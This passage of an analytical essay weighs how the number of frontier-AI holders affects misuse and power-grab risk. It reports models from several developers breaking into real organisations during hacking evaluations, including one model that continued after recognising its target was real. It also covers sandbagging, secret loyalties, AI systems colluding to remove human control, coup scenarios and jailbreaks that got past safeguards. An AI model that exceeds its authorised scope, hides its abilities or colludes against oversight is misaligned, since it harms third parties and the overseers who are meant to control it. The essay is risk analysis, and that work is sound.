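The formula assumes that holders fail independently. If they tend to fail together, and each one's own risk stays the same, the chance that at least one fails goes down, just as correlated errors weaken the curse. For ten holders with a 1% risk each, that chance is 9.6% if they fail independently and 1% if they would all fail in exactly the same circumstances. If half of each holder's risk comes from a supplier they all use and half from its own mistakes, the chance is 5.4%.

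When such holders fail, however, many fail at once. If each of ten holders has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, all ten would fail in the same year 1% of the time if they are identical, but practically never if they are independent. Failing together is worse if the holders that have not failed are the ones who would contain the damage. A shared supplier may also add a new risk to each holder's existing risks. If each holder has a 1% risk from its own mistakes, adding a 0.5% chance of a fault at the supplier raises the chance that at least one of the ten fails from 9.6% to 10.0%.

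Several frontier developers shared a supplier in 2026: Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Developers switch off the usual safeguards for these tests to see what a model can do. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had compromised outside organisations during testing with Irregular. Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes.

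Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this happened. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that models had entered real systems in six of them, affecting three organisations in all. In one run, the model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a larger search brought the number of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same partner.

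The three models in Anthropic's first review behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but then rejected it. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison, though the differences might mean that newer models are safer.

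Irregular traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which the invented name of a target company happened to match a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the later announcements don't describe materially separate incidents. Irregular has an obvious interest in saying so, and Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, though all three involved the open connection. Even so, Irregular is right that there were fewer independent mistakes than announcements.

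The developers shared some weaknesses and had others of their own. A fifth developer that hired Irregular that spring would probably have been exposed to the same fault. One that ran its own tests would have avoided that fault but depended on its own containment, which also failed at OpenAI. According to ComplexDiscovery, OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's and Meta's had an open connection by mistake. At the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, an overly broad list of permitted websites let a model look up the answers to its test.

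Failures can also spread between holders, and then it is wrong to assume that each holder's own risk stays the same. At OpenAI, what one agent discovered became available to hundreds of others, and METR found that together they achieved things none could have managed alone. If one developer's runaway agents passed their discoveries to another developer's agents, or stole access from that developer, each developer would be more likely to fail.

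### Holders who make others safer

An added holder can also make other people's attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose ten holders each pose a 1% risk. An eleventh joins with the same risk but repairs so much software that the others' risk falls to 0.8% each. The combined risk drops from 9.6% to 8.6%. Lowering the others' risk to 0.9% would have been enough to offset the newcomer's own. With a hundred others, lowering it to 0.99% would be enough, because the same repair protects against all of them, so defenders are worth more when many people can attack.

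Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. In several of their models, including one about software flaws, the growth favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, an attacker and a defender might separately search a program with ten flaws. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed. If each side has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker succeeds 9.5% of the time. This rises to 61% when the chance is 10%, and to 94% when it is 50%. At higher chances the defender misses so few flaws that the attacker's success rate falls, to 61% at 90% and 9.5% at 99%.

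Giving defenders a head start avoids the dangerous middle of this range. If the defender finds 90% of the flaws while the attacker still finds only 10%, the attacker succeeds 9.6% of the time. This is the argument for sharing a model first with organisations that maintain important software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because it takes time for defenders to write repairs and for users to install them.

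When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, hosted AI services were little help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders trusted access. The open model helped Hugging Face investigate the attack but not prevent it, and anyone else could have downloaded the same model.

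Software favours defenders because they can repair it quickly and copy the repair everywhere. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can keep up in general, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. They rate the risk of misuse as high if private developers continue under light regulation, partly because they expect some to release very capable models openly. They rate it as low under a single American national project, though they consider the risk of authoritarian rule high there. These ratings are judgements, but the distinction between software and biology is persuasive. Giving another hospital frontier access might make hospital software safer, but it would do much less about an engineered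 virus and would add a place from which somebody could steal the means of designing one.

### Detection and punishment

The risk also depends on monitoring. Suppose that a hundred holders each have a 1% chance of attempting something harmful, and that monitoring stops four attempts out of five. The chance of at least one success falls from 63.4% to 18.1%, about the same as if the developer had cut the number of holders to twenty without monitoring them. A monitored service can therefore have many more users than an unmonitored one at the same level of risk. But if the monitoring team stays the same size while the number of users grows, each user's chance of getting away with misuse rises, and so does p.

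The incidents of 2026 don't suggest that four out of five is realistic yet. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, a week after the height of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first review, and neither had noticed anything. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, reported in October that developers' agents had read confidential records at Indian organisations during tests. None of those organisations had detected it, according to Eurasia Review. The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) reports that criminals had separately used similar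 tools against Indian targets.

Punishment deters people only if they expect to be identified and held responsible in court. When a model acts without instructions, it is uncertain whether a court would hold anyone responsible. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear, because the offence requires somebody to break in knowingly. Liability for carelessness might be a better deterrent than criminal law here. Penalties can't deter a model, but the prospect of one could persuade a company to check its test machines' internet connection.

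### Can anyone estimate the risk from one more holder?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are among the richest and most experienced AI developers, and models from all four entered systems without permission. It would therefore be rash to assume that a competent new developer adds almost nothing to the risk. But these cases aren't enough to determine p for a fifth developer, or for a bank that receives access from one of the four.

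One reason is that p refers to large-scale harm. None of these break-ins came close to that, and nobody knows how many of them to expect for every catastrophe. The count also depends on who has looked. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and a holder that has never searched its records has no incidents to report, so the public cases are a minimum. The shared tester makes it hard to say how many separate failures there were. The companies have also changed their procedures since then, so even a perfect count would describe past conditions.

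Knowing why each incident happened would also help. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. A new developer might not have the same problem if the cause was one company's training, but every new developer will have it if any capable model learns the behaviour when its training rewards success at hard tasks.

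Expert surveys estimate risk for the world as a whole, not for each holder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about harms over the next five years. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the category included misuse, accidents and models acting against their users' wishes. If ten equally risky and independent holders were responsible for all of that risk, each would have a 2.4% chance of causing a catastrophe over the five years. With a hundred holders, each would have a 0.24% chance. The survey result is consistent with both cases, but an eleventh holder in the first would be ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe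 as a hundred-and-first in the second.

The risk of accidents during testing may depend more on the number of test runs than on the number of holders. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, and Irregular reports fewer than one in 10,000 runs for its advanced simulations. If Anthropic's rate applied everywhere and runs were independent (which they weren't quite, since four of the six hit the same organisation), a developer would have an even chance of at least one break-in after about 16,000 runs. Two developers with 8,000 runs each would together have the same chance. If they merged, only one company would have to get its containment right instead of two, but this risk would fall only if the merged company also ran fewer tests or ran them more safely.

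## Do more independent holders make a power grab harder?

Each extra holder is another opponent for anyone who attempts a power grab, but might also attempt one. Adding holders therefore helps only if they are good enough at stopping one another.

### How a capability gap replaces supporters

Anyone who seized a state in the past needed many people's help. Dean describes political power as resting on labour in *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay of personal views written for the blog of an OpenAI team that works on the concentration of power. Soldiers and police enforce a ruler's orders, officials carry out the policies, and taxpayers fund it all, so each group has some power to refuse. The worry is that machines could do the work of the soldiers and officials, and that revenue from data centres could replace taxes on wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual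 Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part.

Forethought applies this reasoning to coups. Mature democracies rarely see even attempted military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems replaced the soldiers and obeyed one person, that person wouldn't have to persuade anyone. But an army would have to adopt such systems first, and many people would examine them before that happened. Exclusive access could give a plotter similar power without the army's cooperation.

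The argument assumes AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, political strategy and persuasion. If those systems were as efficient as the human brain by 2030, Forethought thinks a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. That would be far more labour than the world now devotes to such work. Armies, intelligence agencies and political parties rely on employees, who may resign, refuse or talk to a journalist. A plotter with exclusive access to these systems could have the same work done by software that follows instructions.

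How the plotter would use it depends on who they are. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research and then most other work, earns trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to build small drones and uses the drones to attack military and political leaders. In another, a president keeps the best hacking tools for a small circle of officials. By then the army has replaced many soldiers with machines, and the president uses the tools to disable some of them and take control of the rest. One developer's AI might have designed most of the machines with the same software, so a few flaws could be enough to make this possible.

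A president could also seize power without weapons. Superhuman AI advice could help the president win elections by large margins, find gaps in constitutional safeguards and choose which opponents to prosecute. Each step might look defensible by itself, and opponents relying on ordinary lawyers and strategists might not see where the steps were leading until it was too late.

In all these cases, the plotter's advantage comes from the gap between their capabilities and everyone else's. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same powerful systems, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. A weaker model that nobody else can match may therefore be more useful to a plotter than a stronger one that all their opponents have too.

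Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* how such a gap could open between companies that are now close together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead could make several years' worth of ordinary progress in those months. Its rivals would still be only a few months behind, but their models might be useless against its own. In Cotra's example, people would have to rely entirely on Claude, Anthropic's model, to protect themselves from Claude.

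Much of this is uncertain. In April 2025 Forethought judged that AI was too limited to help significantly with a coup, and that armies hadn't deployed enough autonomous weapons for someone to bring down a government by hacking them. A year later, Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws in software, but that skill isn't enough to build drones. A secret army would also need land, metal and electricity, which are harder to hide than computing. Forethought answers that a company could build its factories openly, for ordinary products, and convert them only when somebody challenged it. That is possible, but a company growing that fast would alarm its government long before it converted its factories. The argument is more convincing for a head of state, who already commands an army and can give legal reasons for demanding exclusive access.

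### How other holders could stop an attempt

Cotra compares the problem to policing, where officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. An actor without access to frontier AI may be unable to recognise what a plotter is doing with it, let alone respond.

Another holder could help detect a plot early. Preparations would use a lot of computing power, and Forethought wants developers to tell trusted outsiders who is using their systems, for what purpose and on what scale. A plotter might hide a model's abilities by instructing it to perform badly on tests. Another developer with a similar model is harder to fool because it knows roughly what a model of that size and cost should be able to do.

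Independent access matters even more for finding secret loyalties. An auditor whose AI is much weaker than the developer's may miss a loyalty the developer has hidden well. The developer can't reliably audit itself either, since the AI systems it uses for checking might have the same loyalty. A second developer with similarly capable AI could check the first one's models using systems the first one didn't help build. It would still need access to the models' internal workings and training data, which companies are reluctant to show a competitor.

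An employee who discovers a plot can expose it, and Forethought recommends protecting such employees and designing AI systems to alert outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. But exposing a plot helps only if others believe the employee and can act. A legislator who hears that a chief executive has planted a secret loyalty in military software needs an expert who can test the claim within days. If all the qualified experts work for the accused, the legislator may be unable to confirm it.

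Other holders could also resist more directly. Systems from several developers could monitor one another wherever a betrayal would do great damage. An army could buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single supplier controlled enough of them to stage a coup. Forethought points out that this would achieve little if every supplier had used the same developer's AI to design its weapons. The loyalty of all the weapons would then depend on that one developer.

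These protections depend on other holders keeping their access during the crisis. Customers with revocable accounts, like the fifty in the earlier example, can't do much to stop a coup if they lose access on the day it happens. A rival company also can't arrest anyone, but if its staff discover that another company's chief executive is planning a coup, they can warn the government, help it secure its systems and provide AI that hasn't been compromised.

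The blocking probability is the chance that a given holder detects and stops another holder's power grab. The holder has to notice the attempt, be willing to act and succeed, so the probability can be low even when each step is fairly likely. For example, a company that has a 50% chance of noticing, an 80% chance of being willing to act if it notices and a 75% chance of succeeding if it acts will block only 30% of attempts.

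### A model of blocking

The following model is an original illustration, not one that Forethought or any other source proposes, and its numbers aren't estimates. Suppose there are n holders, one of whom attempts a power grab. Each of the others independently blocks it with probability b. The attempt succeeds only if all n − 1 of them fail to block it, and the chance of that is:

S = (1 − b)^(n − 1)

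If b is 0.6, a plotter succeeds 40% of the time against one other holder, 16% against two and 6.4% against three. With no other holders, the plotter always succeeds, which is too pessimistic because courts, soldiers and voters might still resist. But if that resistance is equally effective however many holders there are, it reduces every success rate by the same proportion and doesn't affect the comparison.

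Any holder might be the plotter, however. If each has a small chance a of making an attempt over some period, n holders make about n × a attempts between them. The chance of a successful power grab is then about:

R = n · a · (1 − b)^(n − 1)

The table shows this risk relative to the risk with a single holder, so the value of *a* doesn't matter as long as it is small.

| Number of holders | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.6 |
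|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 3.72 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 0.40 | below 0.01 |
| 20 | 2.70 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |

When holders are good at blocking, adding even a second one reduces the risk. When b is 0.3, the second and third holders increase the risk, the fourth starts to reduce it, and it falls below the single-holder level only once there are seven. When b is 0.1, that takes 35 holders. A country that went from one holder to three or four, all weak at blocking, would have made a power grab more likely.

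The turning point follows from comparing the risk for n holders with the risk for n + 1. Adding one multiplies the number of possible plotters by (n + 1)/n and each plotter's chance of success by (1 − b). The product of the two is less than 1 only if:

n > (1 − b)/b

For b = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.67, so adding a second holder helps. For b = 0.3, it is 2.33, so adding another holder helps only if there are already at least three.

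The formula assumes that a newcomer is as likely to plot as anyone else, which needn't be true. Suppose there is one holder, b is 0.3, and the second holder would never attempt a power grab. The risk then falls by 30% instead of rising by 40%. In this case the second holder reduces the risk as long as it is less than 43% as likely to plot as the first. A court's technical staff or a legislature's audit office may therefore be a better addition than another ambitious company, even if both are equally good at detecting plots. (They would have to be real holders, with access that the people they watch can't withdraw.)

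The chance that somebody attempts a power grab may also change with the number of holders. Forethought expects that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. A capable rival may remove that opportunity, so more holders could reduce the number of attempts as well as the success rate. With b at 0.3, a second holder would lower the risk by 30% if its presence made each holder half as likely to try.

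Rivalry could have the opposite effect if each holder fears that another will move first. With b at 0.6, the risk with two holders is 0.8 times the risk with one. If mutual suspicion made each holder 25% more likely to attempt a power grab, that reduction would disappear. Both a and b may depend on how the holders regard one another, so values measured in a calm year could be wrong in a crisis.

A large capability gap can leave only one holder that matters in practice. If the leading company is so far ahead that nobody else could stop it, b is close to zero for all its rivals. The formula would then count each rival as an extra danger, but companies that can't stop the leader probably can't seize power over its objection either. One of five developers with similar models could gain such a lead within a few months, even if all five were still releasing models.

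### What past coups suggest

There is no record of AI-enabled coups from which to estimate b, but Forethought counts more than 200 successful conventional coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have become less common in recent decades, while concern has grown about elected leaders who remove the checks on their power.

The plotters in these coups didn't need to defeat everyone. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. In those cases, most of the army had the weapons to stop the coup but didn't use them. In the blocking model, an actor's strength is therefore a poor guide to b unless the actor is also likely to act. Nine companies with excellent models might still do nothing to stop a power grab.

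Forethought says that coups often succeed by making success look inevitable, which discourages opposition. A colonel takes a large risk if he resists a coup alone and a much smaller one if other units resist with him. His decision therefore depends on what he expects the others to do, and theirs depend partly on what they expect of him. Loyal soldiers may give in to a plot that most of them dislike because each believes the others have accepted it. In a stable democracy, the same mechanism protects the government because each soldier expects the rest to refuse to join a coup.

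This conflicts with the model's assumption that holders block independently. Suppose that b is 0.6 on average, but that in half of all attempts the holders expect one another to resist, and each blocks with probability 0.9. In the other half they believe the plotter has already won, and each blocks with probability 0.3. With two holders, the risk is still 0.8 times the risk with one. With four it is 0.69 times instead of 0.26, and with ten it is 0.20 instead of less than 0.01. More holders still reduce the risk, but by much less, because many of them fail to block in the same attempts.

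AI could strengthen this effect. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army has come to depend on the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it, and it tells everybody at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters need only a small force because their opponents give up. If different units used advisers from different developers, some would get conflicting reports and might call their colleagues to check. In that situation, an extra holder contributes reliable information about what everyone else is doing.

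Governments have also tried to prevent coups by adding armed forces, which political scientists call counterbalancing. A ruler who distrusts the army may set up a presidential guard or a militarised police force outside its chain of command. The argument for a second AI holder is quite similar. A rival force might make a coup harder to carry out, but it might also anger the army and give it a reason to attempt one, so the effects on b and a need to be measured separately. The work of two political scientists is a good place to start estimating these effects from history. Erica De Bruin studies counterbalancing, and Naunihal Singh analyses coups as a problem of coordination among officers. Forethought explains how past coups succeeded but doesn't show how much an extra rival force reduces the risk.

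Even good estimates from coups would need adjusting for AI. A presidential guard answers to the president, so it may stop his generals from overthrowing him, but it doesn't protect the country from him. Private AI companies don't answer to the head of state in the same way, so they could be a better check on his power. But a guard is armed and stationed near the palace, while an AI company would have to work through people who are.

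The timing also differs. A military coup usually has to become visible before it can succeed, because tanks have to leave their bases. A secret loyalty could spread from one generation of AI systems to the next for years while everything seemed normal. Other holders would have longer to find it, but they would have no sign that they should look. Rival army units also have roughly similar weapons, so the number of units matters. If one AI developer moves as far ahead as Cotra fears, anyone who relies on the comparison with coups will overestimate what the others can do.

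### When holders join the plot

In the model, every holder who isn't plotting is a possible obstacle, but some might prefer to join. A holder who joins stops blocking and may bring staff, computing power and contacts. With four holders and b at 0.6, a plotter acting alone succeeds 6.4% of the time. If one of the other three joins, the chance rises to 16%, and if two join, it rises to 40%. Collusion can therefore undo most of the benefit of having several holders.

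Companies that compete for customers may still have close connections. L.A. Times' *The Jensen Huang affair is a warning against market concentration* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that the chip-maker Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI, guaranteed $105 billion for the development of its data centres and planned to invest $10 billion in Anthropic. Two of the leading developers therefore depend on the same supplier, which could put pressure on both, and a shock to that supplier would weaken both at once. These ties don't suggest that anyone is planning a power grab.

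VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that the leading companies are also creating a national structure to govern themselves. Regular contact could help companies notice when one of them is behaving strangely, and an agreement to inspect one another would raise b. But the same contact could also help their leaders reach a private understanding. Which effect is larger depends on details such as whether outsiders attend the meetings and whether inspectors report to anyone except the companies.

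But a would-be partner has a strong reason to refuse. Forethought warns that after a successful coup, the leader could replace even their closest allies with AI systems. Past dictators had to keep rewarding the people they depended on. A plotter who no longer needs anybody can't credibly promise to share power, so a sensible executive would see that helping might leave them with nothing. Two holders of equal strength might trust each other as long as neither could win alone. Recruiting a partner is also dangerous, since anyone who hears the offer can report it.

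AI systems could collude even if the people in charge of them don't. Cotra considers a future in which the American and Chinese armies both depend on AI and both countries have failed to give their systems the right goals. The two countries' systems might cooperate against both governments despite their different goals, because each would gain from removing human control. Developers are likely to train their models in broadly similar ways, which makes it more plausible that the models would share this fault. If they did, adding a developer would add almost no protection against its competitors' models, even if the companies competed fiercely.

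Shared faults also limit how much adding holders can reduce the risk of an ordinary power grab. Suppose that b is 0.6, but that in 10% of attempts the plotter can exploit a flaw in something all the holders use and completely disable their resistance. A plotter's chance of success can then never fall below 10%, while each extra holder is one more possible plotter. Relative to the risk with a single holder, the overall risk falls to 0.62 with five holders, then rises back to 1.00 with ten. After the fifth holder, removing the shared flaw would be better than adding another holder who has it.

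### When a government can command them all

If every company obeys the head of government, having ten companies instead of one doesn't make it harder for that leader to seize power. Some might refuse, and Forethought thinks contracts could give them grounds to refuse. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and a developer could build some of those terms into the model so that it refuses certain requests. But courts have to enforce contracts, and a president who is seizing power may ignore the courts.

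Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalisation, the executive branch would control frontier model releases and the details of the goals that developers train into the models. A government that had done this lawfully, for national security, would have removed most of the independent opposition before anyone attempted a power grab. Forethought's case against a single national project rests partly on this danger.

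More companies could even help a president who needs just one of them. If each leading developer has a 10% chance of agreeing to join an unlawful plan, and they decide independently, the president's chance of finding a partner is 10% with one developer, 41% with five, and 65% with ten. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the least scrupulous company decides whether the president gets help. Companies that refuse could still expose the plan, so the overall effect of adding a company depends on whether those that refuse usually expose it or stay silent.

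Holders in other countries are harder for a government to compel. An American president can't order a British or Chinese developer to stand aside, and a foreign developer could give the president's opponents a model after every domestic company had cut them off. Forethought suggests supporting frontier development in several countries partly for this reason. But a foreign holder may seek power itself. A dictatorship with a large lead in AI could threaten the democracies that its developers were supposed to help keep in check.

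### When wider access helps a plotter

Extra holders may also make it easier to start a coup. Plotters can sometimes succeed without overwhelming force by disrupting the right systems at the right moment. During a disputed election, for example, a dozen people might disable the networks that legislators, journalists and local commanders use to find out what is happening. A few years ago, that might have required a large team of skilled hackers. With a model like Mythos Preview, a smaller and less expert group could perhaps do it, so there would be fewer people who might have second thoughts or report the plan.

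On this view, spreading access adds holders who might attempt a power grab and also reduces the number of collaborators each one needs. In the model, this raises a for everybody, including people who could never have taken control of a government themselves but could help somebody else do so. Forethought expects social turmoil to increase the risk of coups, and attacks on essential services would add to that turmoil even if the attackers had no political aims.

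Disruption alone, such as shutting down a capital's telephones, doesn't give anyone control of the country. A plotter still needs officials and soldiers to obey, or machines to replace them. Defenders with the same tools can also fix flaws in the most important systems before an attack. Small groups with hacking tools therefore seem most dangerous as partners of someone who already has a claim to rule, such as a defeated president who needs a few days of confusion.

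Restricting access to very few people can also help a group plotting to seize power, because the group would know exactly whom to bribe, threaten or infiltrate. The L.A. Times piece makes a similar point about foreign espionage, arguing that people with so much control over the AI industry become single points of failure. A plotter who captures the only holder gains exclusive access without building anything, whereas capturing one of five equal holders would leave four possible opponents.

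Competition between holders might also weaken an older protection, the need for human supporters. Companies and armies that fear falling behind have a reason to replace people with AI, even before testing the systems properly. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions that resist this pressure will lose out to those that give in. People could then lose their influence over governments without anyone planning a coup. The blocking model does not cover this case, because there is no plotter for the other holders to stop.

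Cotra also warns that keeping several companies at the same level would stop any one of them from dominating, but the close race would leave each with less time to make sure its own models are safe. It would also be difficult to arrange, since nobody can control the progress of private companies that precisely. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and in training models to obey the law instead of the company. Both are meant to prevent a dangerous gap between the leader and everyone else without relying on a set number of equal competitors, and both would need independent verification.

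### How likely is a power grab, and by whom?

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, gives probabilities for the main ways in which a small group could take control of humanity's future. The post, which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the overall chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 23%. Routes through the leaders of AI companies add up to only about 8%. Presidents, prime ministers and dictators play a part in more than half of the total. In the two likeliest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company.

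These figures apply only if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and somebody works out how to make AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If nobody does, people might lose control to the AI systems themselves, which is a different catastrophe. If there were a 50% chance that both conditions would hold, and small groups could not take control otherwise, the overall chance would be about 12%, not 23%.

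The estimates also rely heavily on judgement. nonplus combines intuitive guesses about the totals with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses, and the stated ranges are wide. There is no series of past cases to check the numbers against, so the difference between 23% and, say, 15% shouldn't carry much weight. The ranking of the routes is more useful because it rests on an argument that others can examine.

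That argument concerns the company's own government, which can notice the company's growing power and is strong enough to stop it. A head of government doesn't face this obstacle. In the model, the state is one holder that is much more likely to block a plot than any rival company is, so adding a rival helps far less than having the government there. If a government would stop 80% of company plots and one rival company would stop 30% of the rest, the rival would lower the plotter's chance of success from 20% to 14%.

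A state might no longer be able to stop an AI company if its army and police depended on that company's AI, as in a scenario Cotra describes. Her scenario and nonplus's lower figure for company leaders rest on different assumptions, mainly about how quickly the leading developer could pull ahead and whether officials would notice in time. If progress is slow enough for a government to react, it probably will, and the danger of a power grab then shifts towards the government. Very fast progress may give the company the advantage before officials understand what it has built.

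Adding another American developer would most directly affect the risk from company leaders, which is the smaller part of nonplus's total. Even if it halved that risk, the total would fall only from about 23% to 19%. It would reduce the rest only if the new developer was willing and able to resist its own government, and it might increase the rest if the developer became the partner that a president was looking for. Another holder outside the president's control, such as a legislature with its own technical staff, could do more against a presidential power grab. Neither holder would do much about an autocracy that was already ahead.

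## How many actors hold frontier access today, and how long can the number be kept small?

In late 2026, the number of actors with frontier access ranges from three to hundreds of millions, depending on the level of access. A few companies can train a frontier model. A larger group, probably well over two hundred organisations, can use one with reduced safeguards, and almost anyone can pay to use one with its safeguards in place.

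### Who has access

By a strict count, three companies control the training of frontier models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest restricted model, compares the model only with those of the other two companies, and Cotra places the same three within a few months of one another. A looser count would add Meta and several Chinese developers. An opinion column in Business Standard treats China as the only real competitor to the United States, since Mistral, the leading European developer, has lost a lot of ground. The list is short partly because training is expensive. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 specialised chips.

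Organisations with restricted access are harder to count. Anthropic published figures at first. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. Many supply power, water, health care or software that other organisations rely on. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also joined.

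Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access, which security professionals have been able to apply for since 6 October. The lowest covers defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. It is open to individuals, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security, with up to 75 users each. The highest is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, with up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the American government. Anthropic said that existing Glasswing members would move to the highest tier. It gives no total for any tier, but if 200 member organisations moved and filled all their places, about 5,000 people would have the highest level of access.

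OpenAI and Google haven't published totals either. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August, called Blue and Red, for approved individuals and organisations. In OpenAI's own test, a specialised model for Red members complied with 95.0% of advanced hacking requests. The general model complied with 2.0% for Blue members and 1.5% for ordinary users, so Blue members have hardly more access than the public for that kind of work. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it limited the strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

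Google began more cautiously, then quickly widened access. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that only governments and trusted partners would get Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing flaws. Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable general model, went to selected partners on 30 September. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google forbade them to resell or share their access. Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that people on Google's free plan still had to wait.

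| Date in 2026 | Model | Who had restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations, including those joining |
| 12 June | Claude Mythos 5 | No customers, after a government order |
| 26 June | Claude Mythos 5 | More than 100 American institutions |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved individuals and organisations |
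| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking capabilities | A small group of testers |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Selected partners |
| 6 October | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who pass a review |

The public gets much the same models with more filters. Anthropic sells Claude Fable, a guarded version of Mythos with the same underlying model. When a Fable user asks for something that looks like an attack, a filter blocks the request and a weaker model answers. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the first version, Fable 5.

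Filters also keep the public from using dangerous capabilities in less exclusive models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of whether models could rediscover 1,829 known software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards off, slightly more than the 78.3% that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. If somebody discovered one, the number of people who could misuse these models might rise from thousands to millions in a day. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably discover one eventually, though it could then update the filters.

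### The order of June 2026

A US government order reduced the number of holders in June. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off.

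According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had used the model to identify several software flaws and to write code that showed how to exploit one of them. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) mentions a second reported worry, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

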